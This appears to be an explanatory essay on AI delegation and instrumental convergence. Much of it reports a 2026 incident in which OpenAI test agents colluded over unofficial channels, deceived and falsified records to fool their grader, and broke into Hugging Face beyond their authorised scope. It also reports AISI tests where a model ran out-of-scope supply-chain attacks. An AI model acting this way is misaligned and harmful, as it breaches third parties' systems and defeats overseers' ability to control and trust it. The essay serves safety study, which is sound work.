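|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not asked | Not asked | No suitable route | 1 |
| No | No | Not asked | Blue line | 2 |
| No | Yes | No | Red line | 3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | No suitable route | 3 |

In the second row, the agent doesn't ask about the cathedral because the blue line goes there anyway. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the agent needs 1.75 questions on average:

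½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75.

If it started with the square, it would need 2.25. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about the unreachable bottlenecks first is always optimal in their setting. The agent must eventually settle those questions unless another answer ends the search, and a yes immediately shows that no plan will work.

In simulated mazes with 64 squares, the method used 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a version that included a question about every bottleneck. But it took more than five minutes of computing per maze, so it would need faster approximations to handle a real city.

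Tulli and colleagues showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about every possible location or action and one that asked a single well-chosen question. The thorough robot asked 22 questions in a sightseeing task and five in a coffee-making task. Of the participants, 37 said they would rather buy the robot that asked one question. The preference was clearer for sightseeing, where the gap in the number of questions was larger, but the groups were too small to show that the gap was the reason.

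The method assumes that users can recognise their own unstated subgoals and answer correctly. That may be optimistic, since participants chose the response that matched the best plan only 68 percent of the time. The method also covers only things the user expects to happen on the way to the goal. A tourist's fear of tunnels creates an unstated requirement, but no bottleneck on the tourist's map would lead the agent to ask about it.

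### How much to specify

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a general framework for deciding what to delegate, to whom and with how much control. Several parts of the framework concern how much detail an overseer should give.

Granularity is the size of the requested task. An orchestrator can ask for a finished market report or for one company's revenue in one year. A subagent that gets the larger task has to break it down further, so it needs more information about the purpose.

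Verifiability is how easily the overseer can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, so it matters little who wrote the proof or how. Checking open-ended research can take as long as doing it, so the overseer needs either a subordinate it can trust or extensive supervision. Reversibility also matters, because a person can throw away a bad draft of an email but can't take it back once the agent has sent it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter control over actions such as making financial trades or deleting a database.

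The framework also draws on research into human organisations, including the idea of an authority gradient, a large difference in experience or rank that hinders communication. The term comes from aviation, where a junior pilot may not dare to contradict the captain. The senior person can also overestimate what the junior one knows and give instructions that are too short. Both problems could occur between language models. A capable orchestrator may send a weaker model a brief that only a capable model could follow, and the weaker model may attempt the task without objecting because training has inclined it to agree and comply.

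A zone of indifference is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. Tomašev and colleagues say that for current language models, this includes almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule. So in a long chain of delegation, small changes of meaning can add up even if every agent stays within its authority. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to tidy the customer database. The assistant tells a second agent to remove inactive customers, and the second tells a third to delete everyone who hasn't ordered for a year. Each order looks harmless to the agent that receives it, but the company loses the records of customers who order every other year.

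Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when an order is permissible but ambiguous, and to question it or ask a human. The Prussian general wanted much the same from his staff officer. An agent that questions too many orders would be as tiresome as the robot with 22 questions, so it would need a way to choose which orders to question. In the simple case of routes and subgoals, it could use bottlenecks to choose.

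The paper argues for its framework mainly from research on organisations and AI safety, and doesn't test it experimentally. The results from *Lost in Delegation* are relevant to parts of it. The orchestrator that rejected the correct year for *A Gathering of Shadows* trusted its subagent too little, which would count as poorly calibrated trust under the framework. The subagent that couldn't open the World Bank's page didn't report the failure, which fits the worry about subordinates who don't speak up. But instructions to report such failures brought only limited gains, so agents will probably need more than permission to object.

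## Subgoals the overseer did not want

The subagents that looked up publication years mostly went wrong because a brief left something out or added something false. A subordinate can also understand the order, plan well and still do harm, because its plan includes a step the overseer would have forbidden. Better planning makes this problem worse, since a better planner finds more of these steps.

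### A robot, two boxes and a camera

The Camera Dropbox task closely resembles an example by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which Shah and Krakovna use in *AGI safety course workbook*. In both, a robot is meant to deliver one box but scores 1 for each box it delivers, and a camera switches the robot off after the first delivery the camera detects.

The robot runs a short program that goes through every possible plan, predicts what would happen, scores the result and carries out the plan with the highest score. It doesn't learn anything. Suppose there are two boxes and the robot can move in four directions. The table shows three of its plans, with invented numbers of moves.

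| Plan | What happens | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Push a box into the hole | The camera switches the robot off | 8 | 1 |
| Push one box in front of the camera, push the other into the hole, then fetch the first | The camera misses the first delivery | 17 | 2 |

The program chooses the last plan, although it has no line of code about cameras or staying switched on. Blocking the camera is a subgoal only in the sense that the best plan happens to include it.

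A planner that looked fewer moves ahead would have behaved better. With eight moves, it compares 4 to the power of 8, or 65,536, sequences, and the best of these delivers one box. With 17 moves, it compares about 17 billion, including one that blocks the camera. The agents that learned Camera Dropbox by trial and error showed the same pattern.

The obvious repair is to correct the score, so that the robot gets 1 for exactly one box in the hole and 0 for anything else. Blocking the camera then gains nothing, as long as the camera works properly. But suppose it sometimes switches the robot off by mistake just before the box goes in. The robot can prevent this by blocking the camera first, which takes five extra moves. If each move costs 0.01, the expected scores are:

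| Chance of a mistaken shutdown | Push the box | Block the camera, then push the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 − 0.08 = 0.91 | 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 | 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 |

With the less reliable camera, the robot blocks it even though its score now matches what the programmers wanted.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

A robot that sweeps floors or stacks shelves would have the same reason to block an unreliable camera. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and their goals, acquire resources and improve their own abilities. Nick Bostrom later gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims increase the chance of achieving almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many capable agents will probably pursue them.

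Shah's exercise lists six subgoals of this kind: to keep operating, to stop anyone from changing the system's goal, to gain resources and power, to become more capable, to trick people into thinking the system is helping them, and to overcome their ability to stop it.

The argument applies only when pursuing a subgoal helps the agent more than it hurts, which isn't the case with the more reliable camera. The subgoal also has to fit the task. A robot with eight moves to make has no use for money, and a robot whose goal is to switch itself off has no reason to keep operating. Most importantly, the argument is about which steps would help an agent that searches for the best plan. Language models learn from human text and then from rewards, and it takes evidence about what they do to tell how closely they resemble such an agent.

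### What OpenAI's agents had been asked to do

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments and, to measure the models' full ability, switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

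Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Both organisations are independent and work on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that nearly all of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

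Each agent had to break into a particular program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Under its instructions, it could use only one specified flaw, and any other method would count as a failure. So the agents had a goal and an explicit limit on how to reach it, as Steinmetz did when headquarters told him to halt near Tholey.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's developers estimate that the specified flaw does not help with 30 to 40 percent of them. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent). These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

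### From a flag to a break-in

The agents' reasoning can be put together as a chain that runs backwards from the goal, much like the driver's route to the airport:

1. To pass, an agent needed its flag. Within hours, some agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything.
2. They expected a grader to read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained this way, so they needed to fool the grader.
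3. To fool the grader, they needed to find out how it worked.
4. Records of other runs might contain clues, and Hugging Face might have such records.
5. Some of the data there was private, so they needed access to Hugging Face's systems.

The chain grew out of the work of hundreds of agents. No single agent planned all of it, and some had other reasons for taking part.

The second step was a mistake. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check their methods, but OpenAI hadn't switched on that check. They could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. The attack therefore came from a mistaken belief about the grading as well as a willingness to break the rules.

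OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also delegated. One with an impossible task passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and many of the recipients split up the work further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the newer agent. Some agents near the end of their budgets were assigned experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, so that the others could learn about the grader.

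### What the agents knew and what they wanted

The agents understood that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "the user only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that such hesitation rarely changed what the agents did.

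Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the grader. They had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. Early accounts described a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find the solutions online.

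| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified the grader as the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records as the main reason for about 30. The two accounts overlap, because an agent might look for the records of other runs for either purpose.

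The break-in, the messages and the approximate numbers are well established. The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of individual runs, which they think cover over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The motives are much less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, assigned the labels, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. They say the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text points this out.

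The evidence fits only part of Shah's list of subgoals.

| Subgoal | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep operating | Mixed. Some agents gave up their own runs to help others |
| Stop anyone from changing the goal | Not among the main findings |
| Gain resources and power | Clear. Agents collected credentials and internet access |
| Become more capable | Clear. They built tools and shared them |
| Trick people | Rare. They aimed nearly all of their deception at the automated grader |
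| Overcome people's ability to stop them | Partial. They got round isolation and security checks |

Self-sacrifice is hard to explain if each agent only searched for the plan that scored highest for itself. Some of the agents that sacrificed themselves thought they had no chance of passing anyway, but others gave up large remaining budgets after the group pressured them.

### Where the behaviour came from

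OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training, which was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its surroundings, gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training program rewarded it. In another task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software it wasn't allowed to see. It found a way to copy the original, and the training program rewarded that too. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way more often as training went on.

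The habit of working together may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide up tasks by exchanging messages through an official tool. It believes the behavior carried over to unofficial channels, which agents had already started to use in training.

Krakovna's part of the workbook has a quiz that classifies failures by whether the training signal was wrong and whether the system competently pursued some goal. If both are true, the failure is specification gaming. In her Lego example, a robot arm should put a red block on a blue one, but its reward depends on the height of the red block's underside, so it turns the block upside down. If the training signal was right but the system competently pursued the wrong goal, the failure is goal misgeneralization. The same incident can evidently belong to both categories. The agents' use of forbidden routes looks like specification gaming,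 because the training program had rewarded such routes. Their loyalty to each other looks more like goal misgeneralization, since rewarding them for using an official tool was not in itself a mistake.

Agents were more likely to join the message board when their task was hard and when they had a large budget for reasoning. An agent that gives up after an hour won't reach the point of attacking anyone, but OpenAI points out that persistence is what makes agents useful for long tasks.

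### Later tests

Other developers' models do this too. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 percent of tests.

In a test that AISI started on 25 July, agents took real actions outside the test's scope. OpenAI says that AISI's instructions named the networks in scope and several systems that were not. AISI identified 19 out-of-scope events. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company's models were responsible for the other 17.

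*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a new test whose results AISI published in September. Everything outside the agent's own environment was simulated. A supply-chain attack slips harmful code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. It completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally detect and block such activity.

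AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. If Astra had merely misunderstood the requirement, stating it more clearly should have helped more. The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. AISI considers it possible, but not proven, that the model would attempt the same thing in reality.

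These rates also depend heavily on the situation. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that Astra proposed its attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the permitted route may have looked as hopeless as it did to many of the agents in July. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that, in its own tests, Astra went beyond the authorised target 0 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for its predecessor, Sol. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model can stay in scope throughout one set of tasks and leave it in more than a quarter of runs on another. A low rate is therefore weak evidence about situations the testers didn't try.

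Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

By December 2026, AISI had tested a further version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the agents were given only the objective of taking control of part of a well-protected simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. A mistake in the network's set-up had opened a shortcut past some of the outer defences.

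This test, again run with the safeguards off, measured ability. It shows how much an agent can now work out when given only a goal, and therefore how many more plans it can choose from. It is not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks rules more or less often than the version OpenAI shelved.

### Treating every goal as part of a larger plan

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who proved the theorem about shared concepts, argued in a 2025 essay that subgoals are safer than final goals because anyone pursuing a goal as a step in a larger plan has a reason not to wreck the rest of the plan. In their example, a cook who cares only about making a chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if the cook is out buying cocoa for the cake, a melted oven or broken eggs would be a problem, because the rest of the recipe still needs them.

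They suggest building AI systems that treat all their goals as parts of a larger project. A system may not know the rest of the project, but it can guess what most projects need. Instrumental convergence helps, because a careful assistant should leave intact for others whatever is useful for nearly every goal. The box-pushing robot would leave the camera alone and the second box where it was, since somebody probably had a use for both.

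In July, this would have changed what counted as success. OpenAI wanted passing scores only as a measure of what its models could do. An agent that treated its task as part of that project would have had no reason to fake a pass, because a fake pass makes the measurement worse. Reporting that a task was impossible would have been the most useful response to it, because that would have helped OpenAI find the faulty items among the 898.

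The agents observed limits of this kind, but mostly for the benefit of their own project. They developed signals to pause or veto an action so they wouldn't damage each other's work. They warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags because they thought looking would disqualify them. One agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private data set from a hacked account, and another vetoed this as social engineering. That was a real ethical limit, but the agent that imposed it told the first one to get the data through Hugging Face instead.

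So the idea works only if the agent serves the right larger project, which is the last of the five conditions. Training that rewards an agent for passing by any means teaches it to treat passing as the whole goal. The limit also protects only what the project needs. Hugging Face's servers had no role in OpenAI's measurement, so an agent could have broken into them without spoiling any other part of it. To rule that out, the agent would have to see the test as part of running a company that obeys the law and wants to protect its reputation. Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't settle how broad a project the agent should consider.

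### Agents with no goals beyond the task

Under another proposal, supervised delegation, an agent makes its own decisions while carrying out a request but has no lasting goals outside the tasks people give it. It interprets each task in context, as a sensible employee would, and doesn't act against an explicit "no", even if it thinks it understands the person's interests better than the person does. It may still refuse tasks that are illegal or unethical.

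The researchers who propose this accept that such an agent would be less useful in some ways. It wouldn't do unrequested favours or prevent its user from making a series of bad choices. In return, people can train the agent to stay within its task, because they can penalise any action outside it, including a helpful one, without having to judge whether the consequences were good.

Training could still produce lasting goals by accident. Suppose an agent learns to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. It learns to avoid the traps, because an agent in a trap can't finish its task. An observer can't tell whether it avoids them for the sake of the task or has come to value its own survival. The researchers suggest sometimes ordering it to walk into a trap and rewarding it for doing so, which would penalise an agent that values survival for its own sake. Developers can't anticipate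 every such case, so users would have to keep reporting misbehaviour after release to help developers train later versions.

Removing lasting goals would probably not have prevented the July attack. The investigators describe agents trying to pass a test within a few days and to help others do the same, and these short-term goals were enough to lead to the attack. A short task leaves less time for harmful subgoals, but the whole incident, from the first messages to the loss of access, took less than a week.

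The requirement to stay within the task would have prevented the attack, since the agents recognised that it was outside their task. But OpenAI had been training them to do the opposite by rewarding out-of-scope actions that it didn't notice. Penalising such actions requires detecting them, and so does rating each action instead of the result. An imperfect detector could also teach agents to hide what they do. At least a fifth of the agents in the records showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions to fool the grader, and about 7 percent managed it in small experiments.

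Supervision was weak in July. On 27 June, an alarm led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already leaving each other messages, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity behind the Hugging Face attack on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. Better supervision is possible. OpenAI says that the instructions and tools it uses in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran both checks after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

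An agent that defers to its overseer also has to know who the overseer is. In July, some agents may have taken requests from other agents as instructions. When they had doubts, they asked on the message board. Only a few considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

In AISI's September simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who read the request would presumably have refused, but the test doesn't show whether Astra would have obeyed the refusal.
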